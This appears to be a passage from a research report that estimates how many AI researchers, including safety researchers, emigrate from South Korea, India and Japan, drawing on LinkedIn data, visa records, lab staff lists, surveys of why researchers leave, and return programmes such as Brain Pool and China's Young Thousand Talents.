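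Uneven LinkedIn coverage, by contrast, tends to inflate the estimated share of AI workers abroad. The 1.1 million profiles cover only a small part of South Korea's workforce of nearly 30 million, and Koreans who live in California have more reason to use LinkedIn than those who have spent their careers at a company in Suwon. If half of the AI workers in South Korea had no profile and the estimate did not correct for this, the true number at home would be 114,000, and the share abroad would be 9 percent instead of 16. The comparison between AI workers and other Korean workers is more reliable than the 16 percent figure because uneven coverage affects both groups.

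#### The wage premium

Suh and colleagues estimate that South Koreans with AI skills earned about 6 percent more than other workers in 2024. The premium was 25 percent in the United States, 18 percent in Canada, and about 15 percent in Britain, France and Australia. Seo adds that the Korean premium was higher in pattern recognition and neuroscience but low in deep learning and machine learning, the skills frontier labs hire for. Oh Sam-il, who heads the bank's employment research team, blames the low premiums on rigid pay structures and a lack of performance-related pay, and thinks they are one of the main reasons people leave.

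The premium is how much more AI workers earn than other workers in the same country, but someone deciding whether to emigrate compares salaries between countries. If an ordinary engineer earned $50,000 in Seoul and $100,000 in California, premiums of 6 and 25 percent would mean that engineers with AI skills earned $53,000 and $125,000. Matching the American premium would raise the Korean salary to $62,500, still half the American one. A higher premium might persuade some people to stay, but most of the gap in this example comes from the difference in general pay between the two countries.

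The 6 percent wage premium is uncertain because profiles don't list salaries, so the study had to estimate them. The bank's survey of employers suggests a higher figure. Small and medium-sized firms said they already paid AI workers 13.8 percent more and would pay up to 18.2 percent more. About 69 percent of large and mid-sized companies planned to hire more AI workers, and many were struggling to find experienced candidates at salaries they would pay. If these companies compete for the same people, the premium will probably rise, as the study predicts.

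Pay is unlikely to be the only cause. *더 큰 연구 무대·보상 찾아 해외로…한국 AI 인재 유출 비상* (이, 2026), an article in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, also mentions research conditions and career prospects. The article reported in October 2026 that 16 percent of AI professionals with work experience in South Korea were working abroad. Both the percentage and the unusual definition of the group match the Bank of Korea study, so this is almost certainly the 2024 figure again. It is not evidence that the share abroad held steady for two more years.

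### Doctoral graduates in the United States

Job histories can miss people who emigrate as doctoral students, but American statistics on doctoral graduates cover them. According to the federal statistics centre NCSES, about 86 percent of Indian graduates and 50 percent of South Korean graduates are still in the United States five years after their doctorates.

Multiplying the number of degrees by these stay rates gives an estimate of how many people each country loses this way. If the class of 2024 stays at the same rates as earlier ones, about 2,280 of its 2,649 Indian graduates and about 530 of its 1,061 South Korean graduates will still be in the United States around 2029. Japan had only 138 graduates, so its stay rate hardly affects the comparison. The estimate is rough because the degree counts cover every field, while the stay rates cover only science and engineering.

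Relative to population, South Korea loses more graduates to the United States than India does, even though only half of its graduates there stay, compared with nearly all of India's. The United States would keep about 10 South Korean graduates for every million people in South Korea, compared with between one and two Indian graduates for every million people in India. This is because many more South Koreans study in the United States, relative to population.

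But South Korea also has more potential returnees. About 530 members of its 2024 class would leave the United States within five years, compared with about 370 Indians, though India has nearly thirty times the population. Some will go to a third country, and only a small fraction will have studied machine learning. Even so, relative to population, Korean universities have a far larger pool of people with American doctorates to hire from than Indian universities do. If safety groups need returnees to found them, South Korea should have an advantage.

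### How a country can keep most of its people and still lose

South Korea has a retention rate of 77 percent among conference authors, but it had a net outflow in 14 of 15 years. Both can be true because net flow also counts arriving foreigners, and South Korea attracts few of them.

South Korea has 23 percent of its own researchers abroad, so it would break even only if people from elsewhere made up 23 percent of the researchers working there. At NeurIPS in 2025 they made up 7 percent. The United States keeps a larger share of its own graduates than South Korea does, but it too would have had a net loss if people with foreign first degrees had made up only 7 percent of the authors working there. It would have had about 94 arrivals and 155 departures, a net loss of around 60 instead of its gain of 2,145.

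A steady outflow doesn't necessarily lower the retention rate, either. Suppose a country has produced 10,000 researchers, of whom 7,700 work at home and 2,300 abroad. In one year its universities produce 1,000 more, and 230 more people leave than return. The country now has 8,470 researchers at home and 2,530 abroad, so its retention rate is still 77 percent. It could have a net outflow every year indefinitely while its research workforce at home kept growing. South Korea's AI workforce roughly doubled between 2010 and 2024 while more people left than arrived.

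The effect on safety research depends on who leaves. If the 230 who left are a random selection, the country has lost about 3 percent of its home workforce and gained 13 percent in new graduates. If they are mostly experienced researchers, the number of people able to supervise a thesis could fall even as the total workforce grows. Neither LinkedIn nor Zeki breaks down its published flows by seniority.

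The two measures imply different policies. A country with low retention has to give its graduates reasons to stay or come back. South Korea already keeps most of its graduates, and could close its gap by recruiting more foreigners or more Koreans who took their first degree abroad.

### Self-reported skills and the missing safety category

Most of these figures depend on how people describe themselves. LinkedIn members add their own skills, and many more have reason to list AI skills now than in 2019. The share of Indian members who count as AI talent more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, and some of that growth must come from people relabelling work they already did. LinkedIn's measures can also rank countries differently. India leads the world in how often AI skills appear on profiles, at three times the global average according to ThePrint, but its share of AI talent is slightly below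 South Korea's.

None of the migration figures identifies safety researchers. LinkedIn divides AI skills into only two groups, engineering and literacy. Zeki assigns people to specialisms, and Stanford HAI uses this data to show that 20 percent of South Korea's AI authors and inventors work on hardware and connected devices, the highest share of any country covered. But Zeki keeps only the 100 most common specialisms, and safety is probably too small a field to be one of them.

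Job advertisement data comes closest to having a category for AI safety. Lightcast, which analyses the advertisements, lists "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment" as skills, in a group with AI ethics, data sovereignty and AI literacy. Stanford HAI reports that the whole group appeared in 0.05 percent of American job advertisements in 2025, compared with 1.7 percent for general AI skills. These figures measure what employers in the United States ask for and don't record where the people they hire come from.

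The Bank of Korea's numbers at least give a sense of scale. Even if all of the world's roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers had been in the United States, they would have made up fewer than one in a thousand of its 780,000 AI workers. At that rate, the 6,300 South Koreans among those workers would include about five safety researchers. The real number could easily be several times higher, because safety teams recruit heavily from doctoral programmes where Koreans are well represented. It would still be small enough to check name by name against the labs' staff and author lists.

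## Who works in the labs and on their safety teams

No count by origin has been found for the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Britain's AI Security Institute, or for the safety team at any lab. The closest substitutes are an analysis of the people OpenAI credited on one model, a leaked list of names from Meta, and American visa records. Only the Meta list comes with a figure for Indians at a frontier lab, and none of the three includes a figure for Koreans or Japanese.

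Company diversity reports would probably not show how many employees emigrated from India or South Korea. American employers usually classify staff by race, which, like a surname, doesn't show whether someone of Asian descent immigrated or was born in the United States. A figure for all of Google would also be a poor guide to Google DeepMind, which is a small part of the company.

### The people credited on GPT-5

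The Economist looked into the backgrounds of 483 people who contributed to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It found that 15 percent of them had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but it gave no figure for India, South Korea or Japan.

Most other studies define origin by first degree, but the 15 percent would include a Canadian with a master's degree from Shanghai. The share with a Chinese first degree may therefore be lower.

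The 483 contributors also include marketing, design and leadership staff. The Economist found that roughly 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, more than twice the GPT-5 figure. Much of that gap could come from the mix of jobs. If only half of the contributors were researchers, and all 72 people with Chinese degrees were among them, the share among researchers would be 30 percent. An Indian share calculated from the same list would have the same problem, and could be too high or too low, depending on how many Indians work in research and how many in other jobs.

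A contributor list also differs from a staff list. It leaves out employees who spent the year on other projects, possibly including safety researchers whose work was unrelated to that release, and it can include people who have since left. It gives someone who helped for two weeks the same weight as someone who led the model's training.

### Meta's leaked list

In July 2025 an X user posted a list that he said came from an anonymous employee and showed all 44 people in Meta's superintelligence team. According to the post, quoted in Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI*, half were from China, 75 percent were first-generation immigrants and 70 percent were researchers. By these figures, the team had a larger share of researchers than the GPT-5 list, but about 13 of the 44 did other work.

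Two of the 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team, or 4.5 percent, were of Indian origin, according to NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*. One took his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. The other co-founded a voice start-up whose whole team was due to join Meta, and NDTV doesn't mention where he studied. The group is so small that if he took his first degree outside India, the share by first degree would fall to 2.3 percent.

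The post gives no figure for South Korea or Japan, but its percentages set a rough ceiling. Seventy-five percent of 44 is 33 immigrants. Subtracting the 22 from China and the two from India leaves about nine from all other countries, so South Korea and Japan together can't have supplied more than that, and may well have supplied none.

Staff lists at these companies also go out of date quickly. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes two people who were reported to have left one of Meta's new labs but had never started there. Others who had announced their departures belonged to the wider superintelligence organisation, not that lab. Anyone counting staff from a list has to decide which of these groups to include and choose a date for the count.

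A list at least gives the total number of people. NDTV's article mostly profiles the two Indians, and readers can calculate their share only because they know there were 42 others. Most press coverage of successful emigrants gives no such total. A newspaper could profile ten Indians at frontier labs without telling readers whether Indians made up 2 percent of the staff or 20 percent.

### Visa records by employer

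The US government publishes a good deal of data on the H-1B, the main temporary work visa for graduates, but most public sources give either the employer or the worker's nationality, not both. The government collects both, because an American employer that sponsors a foreign worker has to give the worker's nationality.

The *H-1B Employer Data Hub* from USCIS, the federal immigration agency, lets users search petitions by employer, place and industry, but not by nationality. USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, lists visa recipients' nationalities but not their employers. It counts 150,647 Indians and 2,289 South Koreans in the 2024 fiscal year.

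Records of green-card sponsorship have become less useful for tracking the nationalities of lab employees. The U.S. Department of Labor's *PERM Record Layout FY2026 Q2* lists a field for the employer's name but none for the worker's citizenship. Earlier data must have included citizenship, since the website MyVisaJobs reported 42,211 certifications for Indians and 8,490 for Chinese citizens in fiscal year 2024.

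The best source for a count by lab is the records of every H-1B lottery for the fiscal years 2021 to 2024, which Bloomberg News obtained by suing the Department of Homeland Security. Bloomberg News' *H1B Visa Statistics* lists columns for the employer's name, the worker's country of birth and nationality and, where the employer went on to file a petition, the job title, salary and field of study. An analyst could count the Indians, Koreans and Japanese in the records for OpenAI or Anthropic. The data are free to download, but no published count of this kind has turned up.

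Such a count should use the 363,024 approved petitions in the files, which exclude most of the duplicates among the roughly 1.8 million lottery registrations. Bloomberg News' *2024-h1b-immigration-data* warns that several employers can register the same person. This inflates the Indian share in particular. The Hoover Institution's *Who wins the H-1B lottery?* analyzed the same records and found that people born in India accounted for 77 percent of registrations but only 67 percent of the petitions that employers filed.

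The larger problem is that the records omit anyone who never enters the lottery. A researcher who already holds an H-1B and moves from Google to Anthropic doesn't need to win the lottery again, and frontier labs recruit heavily from one another. The records also omit citizens, green-card holders and people on other kinds of visa. Universities and research organisations are exempt from the lottery, so the records may leave out some safety non-profits too. American visa records don't cover anyone who works in London, where Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute have their headquarters. The last lottery in the records took place in spring 2023, before the labs did most of their hiring.

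More recently, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut theirs. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for new petitions, mainly for workers coming from overseas. In *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, Munis (2026) argues that the fee is trivial for a lab that wants a few hundred elite researchers but not for a company that sponsors thousands of workers. She also notes that certified applications can cover promotions and transfers, so Anthropic's 59 applications don't mean 59 people arriving in the country.

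#### Why the national average doesn't transfer

H-1B workers as a whole differ a great deal from AI researchers. Among approved petitions, people born in India outnumber those born in China by more than four to one, but on Meta's leaked list, people from China outnumbered Indians by eleven to one. Applying the overall Indian share of 67 percent to Anthropic's 59 applications would therefore give an unreliable estimate of about 40 Indians.

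An older study also found an Indian share far below two-thirds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified 217 leading AI researchers who had published from American institutions between 2010 and 2021. Fifty were from China and 14, or 6.5 percent, were from India. Britain came next with ten and Taiwan with nine, so neither South Korea nor Japan can have had more than nine. Most of the 217 worked at universities and were late in their careers or retired, so they are a poor guide to the staff of a lab that barely existed in 2020.

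The Korean figures show the same mismatch. South Koreans are far more likely than Indians to earn an American doctorate, but relative to population they received fewer than half as many H-1B visas in 2024. The visa goes to software engineers, accountants and doctors as well as researchers, and the biggest sponsors employ all of them. Amazon had 4,644 petitions for new employment approved in the 2025 fiscal year, Meta had 1,555 and Google had 1,050, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025). Even a count limited to Google would mix a few research scientists with a much larger number of other staff.

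### Surveys and training programmes

Visa records have job titles, but few titles would identify a safety researcher. Surveys of the field reach these researchers directly. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected answers from about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey write-up describes their age, gender, politics and career stage, but not their nationality.

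A question about nationality would have been of limited help, because Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of their respondents by posting on LessWrong, an English-language forum popular with people who worry about risks from AI. A Korean engineer who joined a safety team after a machine-learning doctorate and had never read the forum would probably not have taken part. The survey could easily have understated the share of emigrants who reached safety work through universities.

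Training programmes have better records because everyone who wants a place has to apply. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. The field has perhaps 600 full-time technical researchers, so a single cohort is large enough to affect its make-up.

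No breakdown of MATS applicants or fellows by nationality or country of first degree was found. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the education levels of an earlier group of 63 scholars. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks education and current enrolment. It also mentions a separate analysis of gender and race, though race has the same drawback here as in a diversity report.

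A 2025 survey of where former fellows worked can't establish how many end up at frontier labs, let alone how many of those are Indian or Korean. Respondents volunteered, and were probably more successful than the fellows who didn't reply. The published table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at frontier labs and 94 percent of them as working at AI safety organisations, so either the two categories overlap almost completely or there is a coding error.

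A table of applicants, offers and later jobs by country of first degree would be more informative than any staff list, because it would show at which stage people drop out. Suppose 300 of the 2,200 applicants had Indian first degrees and six received offers. Their success rate would be 2 percent, compared with 5.5 percent overall, and the obstacle would lie in preparation or selection. If only 20 had applied and one had received an offer, the success rate would be close to the average, and the question would be why so few applied. Few Indians would work in AI safety in either case, but a university in Delhi would respond differently to each.

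### A count that could be repeated

Until someone publishes such data, the most practical source is the labs' own safety publications, which list their authors. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) shows that a single lab's contributors can be traced. It follows the careers of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and identifies 80 who once had an American affiliation, most of whom are now in China. The same approach would work in the other direction for Indians and Koreans at Western labs.

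The analyst should choose the set of documents before looking at any names. The set could be every safety paper and system card that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Security Institute published in one calendar year. A system card is a lab's description of a new model's tests and risks. Deciding which papers are about safety takes judgement, so two people should apply a written rule separately and report how often they disagreed.

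The next step is to merge the author lists, remove duplicates and drop co-authors who worked elsewhere at the time, such as university professors and visiting fellows. Papers and system cards need separate results because a card may credit hundreds of people who trained or marketed the model, as the GPT-5 list did. A card that credits only the company adds no names.

The analyst then looks up where each person took their first degree. CSET used LinkedIn profiles, CVs, official biographies, Google Scholar pages and other public sources. It did not class people as foreign when their background was unclear. This rule avoids mislabelling Americans as immigrants, but it understates the foreign share whenever information is missing. It is better to count untraced authors as a separate category, and the analyst should never classify anyone by surname alone.

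Publishing combined totals for all the labs would protect privacy, because a table of one eight-person team by nationality would identify its only Korean member.

#### An invented example

Suppose the year's publications have 200 authors who work at the named labs. The analyst can trace the first degrees of 150, and 12 of those degrees are from India. The Indian share is 12 of 150, or 8 percent.

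Twelve people is a small number, so the result needs a margin of error. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula, where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 150, the interval runs from about 4.6 to 13.5 percent. This assumes the traced authors are a random sample of the people who do this kind of work, which is only roughly true. Indians would be about as common among safety authors as among all NeurIPS authors in 2025 at the low end of the interval, and more than three times as common at the high end.

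The uncertainty would be worse for South Korea. If three of the 150 had Korean first degrees, the share would be 2 percent, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.7 percent. The Wilson method suits small groups better than the simpler formula in most textbooks, which would put the lower limit here slightly below zero. Pooling several years would help only modestly. Even with 600 different authors, all of them traced, an Indian share of 8 percent would have an interval from 6.1 to 10.4 percent.

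None of these intervals accounts for the 50 authors the analyst couldn't trace, who could change the result more than sampling error does.

| Untraced authors with Indian first degrees | Indians among all 200 authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6% |
| 4 (the same rate as traced authors) | 16 | 8% |
| 8 (twice that rate) | 20 | 10% |
| All 50 | 62 | 31% |

The last row is extremely unlikely, but the traced data don't rule it out. Following CSET's rule for ambiguous cases would mean choosing the first row. The second row assumes that people with thin online profiles have the same origins as everyone else, which may not be true. For example, recent graduates may have thinner profiles than senior staff and may also be more likely to have studied abroad.

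The analyst could narrow the range by writing to 20 of the 50 untraced people, chosen at random, and asking where they took their first degree. If all 20 replied and two named an Indian university, the best estimate for all 50 would be five, which would bring the total to 17 out of 200, or 8.5 percent. Some would not reply, and the analyst should report how many.

The count would still miss safety staff who publish nothing. Its main advantage is that someone else could repeat it the next year using the same rules. The analyst could also keep a private list of the names and look up the same people five years later, as Sheehan and Zhuang did for Chinese researchers in America.

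## Surveys of why researchers leave, and programmes to bring them back

Staff lists and visa records show where researchers work, but not why they left or what would bring them home. The best evidence on motives comes from South Korea. *Korean researchers seek opportunities overseas despite record funding* (The Korea Times, June 2026) reported that seven in ten young scientists were "actively considering moving abroad" because of low starting pay, rigid hierarchies and heavy paperwork. The figure almost certainly comes from a Bank of Korea survey published in November 2025, and the word "actively" overstates the survey's finding.

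### What the Bank of Korea found

The bank surveyed more than 2,700 people working in science and engineering in South Korea and abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *70% of STEM Workers in Their 20s and 30s Considering Overseas Jobs* reports that 42.9 percent of those in South Korea were considering a move overseas within three years, and that 5.9 percent were making concrete plans. Stanford APARC puts the domestic group at 1,916 people, all with a master's degree or doctorate, which means about 820 were considering a move and about 113 were making concrete plans.

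The 70 percent figure covers only younger respondents. The Asia Business Daily applies it to people in their 20s and 30s, while 이, in Segye Ilbo, applies it only to those in their 20s. The difference matters because someone ready to lead a research group is more likely to be 35 than 26. The press accounts give no response rate, and people thinking of leaving may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

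Pay was the main reason respondents gave, and overseas salaries were on average nearly twice as high. Research environment and professional networks followed at 61.1 percent, and career opportunities at 48.8 percent. But when the bank asked what South Korea most urgently needed to do to advance science and technology, 39.4 percent chose a better research environment and 28.8 percent chose much higher pay.

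The bank also estimated how much each factor mattered, using a logit model, which relates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. Going from "average" to "satisfied" with income lowered the probability of moving abroad by 4.0 percentage points. The same improvement lowered it by 5.4 points for job security and 3.6 points for promotion prospects. Even if the three effects added up fully, they would lower the 42.9 percent only to about 30 percent.

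These estimates may be too high, since an offer from California may make a researcher less satisfied with her salary in Daejeon. They still suggest that higher pay alone would persuade few people to stay. Job security and their children's education mattered relatively more for respondents with doctorates. For those in biotechnology and information technology, the research environment and children's education had the larger effects.

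### Pay, hierarchy and job prospects

The Korea Times article also draws on an internal survey of 1,244 employees at government-funded research institutes, obtained by the newspaper Hankook Ilbo. Respondents could choose several answers. Low pay was the most common answer, with 87.5 percent saying it deterred people from joining and 83.4 percent saying it drove them away. The survey asked about leaving the field, not the country, so the answers don't separate moves to Korean companies such as Samsung from moves abroad.

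South Korea's government-funded research institutes pay badly even by Korean standards. 정 (2026), in *30~40대 출연연 종사자 "퇴직합니다"*, puts the average starting salary in 2025 for a researcher with a doctorate at 54.5 million won. According to The Korea Times, a new university graduate at Samsung earns about the same, and Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, starts researchers with doctorates at $120,000, more than three times as much.

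Hierarchy and paperwork are harder to rank because neither is among the reasons The Asia Business Daily reports from the central bank's survey. But a research arm of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry blames seniority-based pay and evaluations that reward short-term results, which it argues drive out the best performers first, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"The More Capable, the More They Leave"... Korea's AI Talent Outflow Worsens*.

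*신규 박사 3명 중 1명 백수, 역대 최대…'구직 중단' 배 늘어* (이, 2026) reports that a record one in three new PhD graduates has no job, although that figure covers every field, including arts and humanities. Students may also decide to leave well before they reach the job market. The Asia Business Daily's *Rather Than Endure a 1.5 Million KRW Stipend* describes a 28-year-old who chose an American doctorate in robotics after watching older colleagues live for years on about 1.5 million won a month.

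None of these surveys includes a question about AI safety. A researcher who left because nobody in South Korea was hiring for safety work would probably have ticked "career opportunities", as would thousands of chemists and engineers who wanted other kinds of jobs.

### Considering a move and making one

Far fewer people plan to leave than consider it. The Korea Research Institute for Vocational Education and Training studied the intentions of 70,167 people who earned doctorates between 2018 and 2025. *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea* (Yoon, 2026) reports that 17.7 percent of natural scientists and 11.5 percent of engineers in the 2025 class intended to go abroad, the highest shares for both groups in that period. The engineers probably include most of the AI researchers.

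| What the figure measures | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Considering a move within three years | People in their 20s, or 20s and 30s | about 70% |
| Considering a move within three years | All domestic respondents | 42.9% |
| Planning to go abroad after a doctorate | New engineering doctorates, 2025 | 11.5% |
| Making concrete plans to move | All domestic respondents | 5.9% |
| Quit voluntarily during the year | Researchers at 23 public institutes, 2025 | 1.6% |
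| Moved abroad | AI workers who changed jobs in 2024 | 1.4% |

The rows cover different groups, so they don't track the same people from considering a move to leaving. The 1.6 percent comes from 정, who reports that 155 researchers resigned from institutes with 9,524 research posts. At that rate about 5 percent would resign over three years, and some of them would take jobs at Korean universities and companies.

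Voluntary departures of all staff at 25 institutes also fell, from 301 in 2024 to 239 in 2025, and from 128 in the first half of 2025 to 122 in the first half of 2026 (정, 2026, *출연연 떠나는 30대 청년 인력, 이유는*). Hwang Jung-a, the ruling-party lawmaker who compiled the figures, credits the current government's reforms. But the previous government cut research budgets in 2024, so departures might have fallen anyway once funding recovered.

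Still, emigration can be substantial even when fewer researchers leave than say they intend to. The Asia Business Daily reports that the number of Koreans with science and engineering doctorates working in the United States doubled from 9,000 in 2010 to 18,000 in 2021, an average increase of about 800 a year.

### India and Japan

No Indian survey comparable to the Bank of Korea's has been found, so the evidence on Indian motives comes from interviews. Outlook Business' *India's Brightest Minds are Leaving to Make America Great Again* profiles a 27-year-old who left a finance start-up for a master's degree in AI in North Carolina. He says India would have to "outbid America" in career prospects and research as well as pay. Veezhinathan Kamakoti, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says institutes don't buy advanced equipment because they have nobody to use it, and the people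 who could use it don't come because the equipment isn't there.

The magazine's interviews with people who had left or had opinions about leaving help to identify possible motives, but they can't show how common each one is. It would be just as useful to interview people who stayed, such as a computer scientist who turned down an American offer to remain near her parents in Pune.

A professor quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Where Have All the Many Korean Geniuses Gone?* says that Japan regularly surveys the careers of people with doctorates, while the South Korean government lacks proper statistics on the outflow. Comparable figures on why researchers leave are missing for Japan too, but far fewer Japanese emigrate to the United States. The Korea Times reports 10.98 US employment-based visas in the two high-skilled categories for every 100,000 South Koreans, and 0.86 for every 100,000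 Japanese.

### American entry rules since 2025

Whether people can act on these plans depends partly on American visa policy. The $100,000 H-1B fee of September 2025 applies mainly to workers coming from overseas. The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favours better-paid jobs, starting in spring 2026. Both changes hurt outsourcing companies that recruit in Bengaluru more than frontier labs, which pay salaries near the top of the scale.

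The two changes also leave much of the usual path for researchers open. A student who finishes a doctorate in Pittsburgh is already in the country when a lab hires her, so the fee usually won't apply. She may still need to win the lottery, but a lab's salary would improve her chances. Postdoctoral researchers often come on exchange visas instead. The fee is a bigger obstacle when a lab wants to hire someone with a KAIST doctorate directly from South Korea.

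There is little evidence yet on how Indians and Koreans have responded to the fee. The steep fall in Zeki's figures for 2025 is weak evidence of its effect, because the fee was in force for only about the last three months of that year. Certified H-1B applications rose at Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, but the published totals don't give the workers' nationalities. In 2025 a record share of new Korean doctoral graduates planned to leave, but most had probably answered the survey before the fee existed, since Korean universities award degrees in February and August.

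### South Korea's schemes

South Korea has recruited scientists from abroad since it founded a national research institute in the 1960s. A more recent scheme, Brain Return 500, aimed to attract 500 leading researchers by 2017 (허, 강 and 송, *해외 과학기술인력의 국제적 이동 및 직장선택 기준 분석 연구*). Current policy combines awards for scientists already in the country, temporary research posts, visas and computing power.

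The best-known new scheme is South Korea's national scientist programme, announced in November 2025. *South Korea Launches 'National Scientists' Program to Stem AI Talent Drain* (Werner, 2025) reports that it will select about 20 leading scholars a year, or 100 over five years, and give them presidential recognition, research funds and travel support. Ha Jung-woo, the presidential secretary for AI, said that higher pay abroad was only part of the problem and that researchers also care about their colleagues and public respect.

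A prize for established scholars is more likely to keep famous professors in the country than to bring younger ones back. Choi Jun, the economist behind the Bank of Korea survey, argues for prestige in The Asia Business Daily's *They Offer Twice the Salary, How Can They Refuse?*. He points to China's academicians, who receive money, priority for research funds and a say in science policy. A smaller scheme will pay bonuses to the top 1 percent of researchers at highly rated public institutes, according to Money Today's *"Up to 1 million won reward" also for researchers* (2026). Fewer than 100 people would qualify, given the number of research posts at these institutes.

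Brain Pool pays for scientists from abroad, including overseas Koreans, to work at a Korean university, institute or company. *과학기술인재 유치 정책 현황 조사·분석 연구* (최, 2026), a review for a government foundation, finds that the programme brought in about 3,000 people between 1994 and 2023, or roughly 100 a year. Between 80 and 90 percent of the hosts were universities, and only about 3 percent were companies.

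Most Brain Pool stays last between three months and a year, although hosts can apply to extend them. That is long enough to write a paper together but too short to supervise a doctoral thesis from start to finish. Since 2020 a second track, Brain Pool+, has offered senior researchers up to ten years of support if the host intends to give them a permanent post. That length of support is much closer to what someone would need to start a safety group.

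| South Korean scheme | Target | Recruited so far |
|---|---|---|
| National scientists | 100 over five years | No figure found |
| Recruitment of foreign scientists | 2,000 by 2030 | No figure found |
| Brain Pool | No overall target found | About 3,000 by 2023 |
| Brain Return 500 | 500 by 2017 | No figure found |

No separate budgets for these schemes were found either, nor any list of recruits by research topic. The total does not show whether Brain Pool hosted any safety researchers.

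South Korea has made visas easier to get. The K-Tech Pass, introduced in 2025, promises a decision within two weeks, lets spouses work and offers a path to permanent residence after three years. Another programme speeds up permanent residence and citizenship for foreigners with graduate degrees from the country's science and technology institutes. But Korean citizens working abroad don't need a visa to return. 최 criticises current policy for treating Korean students abroad, ethnic Korean researchers settled overseas and researchers of foreign nationality as a single group, though each group stays away for different reasons.

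The review also included a survey of about 500 people who had attended Korean research and policy events in American cities. Predictable administration, an unbroken career path and help with settling in mattered most to whether they would stay in South Korea. People who go to such events are probably more open to moving to South Korea than most emigrants are.

Help with computing is more recent. Werner reports that the government plans to share capacity from a purchase of 260,000 Nvidia chips with domestic labs that lack it. 이 (2026) reports in *비자·연구비·GPU까지 늘렸지만… AI 인재 지원은 아직 '따로따로'* that by October 2026 policy had expanded to cover family settlement, research grants, teams to work with and graphics processors, but the support was still piecemeal. A returnee might win a grant from one programme, then have to apply to another for the processors needed for the research.

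The shortage of permanent jobs could undo much of this. 정 reports that the 23 public institutes had only nine more research posts in 2025 than in 2021. Nearly 58 percent of the people they hired in 2025 were on non-permanent contracts, and four in five of the non-permanent staff hired since 2023 had contracts of two years or less. In the Bank of Korea's model, job security had the largest effect of the three factors, ahead of pay.

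### Indian and Japanese schemes

India's best-known recent scheme is the VAIBHAV fellowship, which the Department of Science and Technology launched in 2023 for scientists of Indian descent who work abroad. It pays them to spend one or two months a year at an Indian institution for up to three years while keeping their foreign jobs. The older Ramanujan Fellowship supports younger researchers for up to five years after they return. In late 2025, officials were also drafting a plan to bring established professors of Indian origin to leading Indian universities.

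Ray (2026), in *India's AI playbook*, notes that recent Indian policies aim to retain and attract talent, but figures on how many AI researchers have returned through them are missing, and there is no sign that any of those researchers work on safety. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, told Outlook Business that many emigrants later mentor young people in India. VAIBHAV could turn this mentoring into regular supervision, though a student who sees her adviser for six weeks a year would still need someone on campus for the rest of the year.

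In 2025, Japan announced the J-RISE Initiative, a package of about 100 billion yen to attract researchers from abroad. Relatively few Japanese scientists emigrate, so Japan has fewer people to bring home and depends more on recruiting foreigners. Shin thinks an exclusionary social environment has made it hard for Japan to keep the foreign students it already attracts.

### China's Young Thousand Talents programme

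Neither the Korean nor the Indian schemes have been evaluated as thoroughly as China's Young Thousand Talents programme. China set it up in 2010 for scientists and engineers under 40 working overseas. It offered them generous income subsidies and grants to build a research group in China, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. Very few non-Chinese researchers took part.

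Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) compared the returnees with similar Chinese scientists who had stayed abroad in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* Both groups had gone to college in China and earned doctorates overseas at the same institutions, in the same fields and at around the same time. This rules out simple explanations for differences between the two groups, such as returnees having attended better universities.

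Those who accepted were good scientists, but as a group they had published less before returning than the most productive scientists. Inside Higher Ed reported this as a failure to attract top talent. Shin's explanation is that the most successful emigrants have the most to give up. He says China responded by asking them to collaborate from abroad instead.

SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* reports that, after returning to China, recruits published 27 percent more papers than their peers overseas, and 144 percent more as last author. In many sciences the last author leads the group that did the work, so the last-author figure is the study's closest measure of whether returnees start their own groups.

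If a scientist abroad publishes ten papers, three as last author from her own group and seven for other people's groups, the matching returnee would publish about 12.7, with about 7.3 as last author and 5.4 for other people's groups.

Most of the gain seems to have come from the returnees' larger budgets and teams. It shrank considerably once the analysis accounted for them. *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (Axios, 2023) reports that the study's researchers also identified these resources as what drove productivity. The programme was supposed to provide money and staff, so this doesn't mean it failed, but a scheme that offers only travel costs and an award shouldn't be expected to produce the same results.

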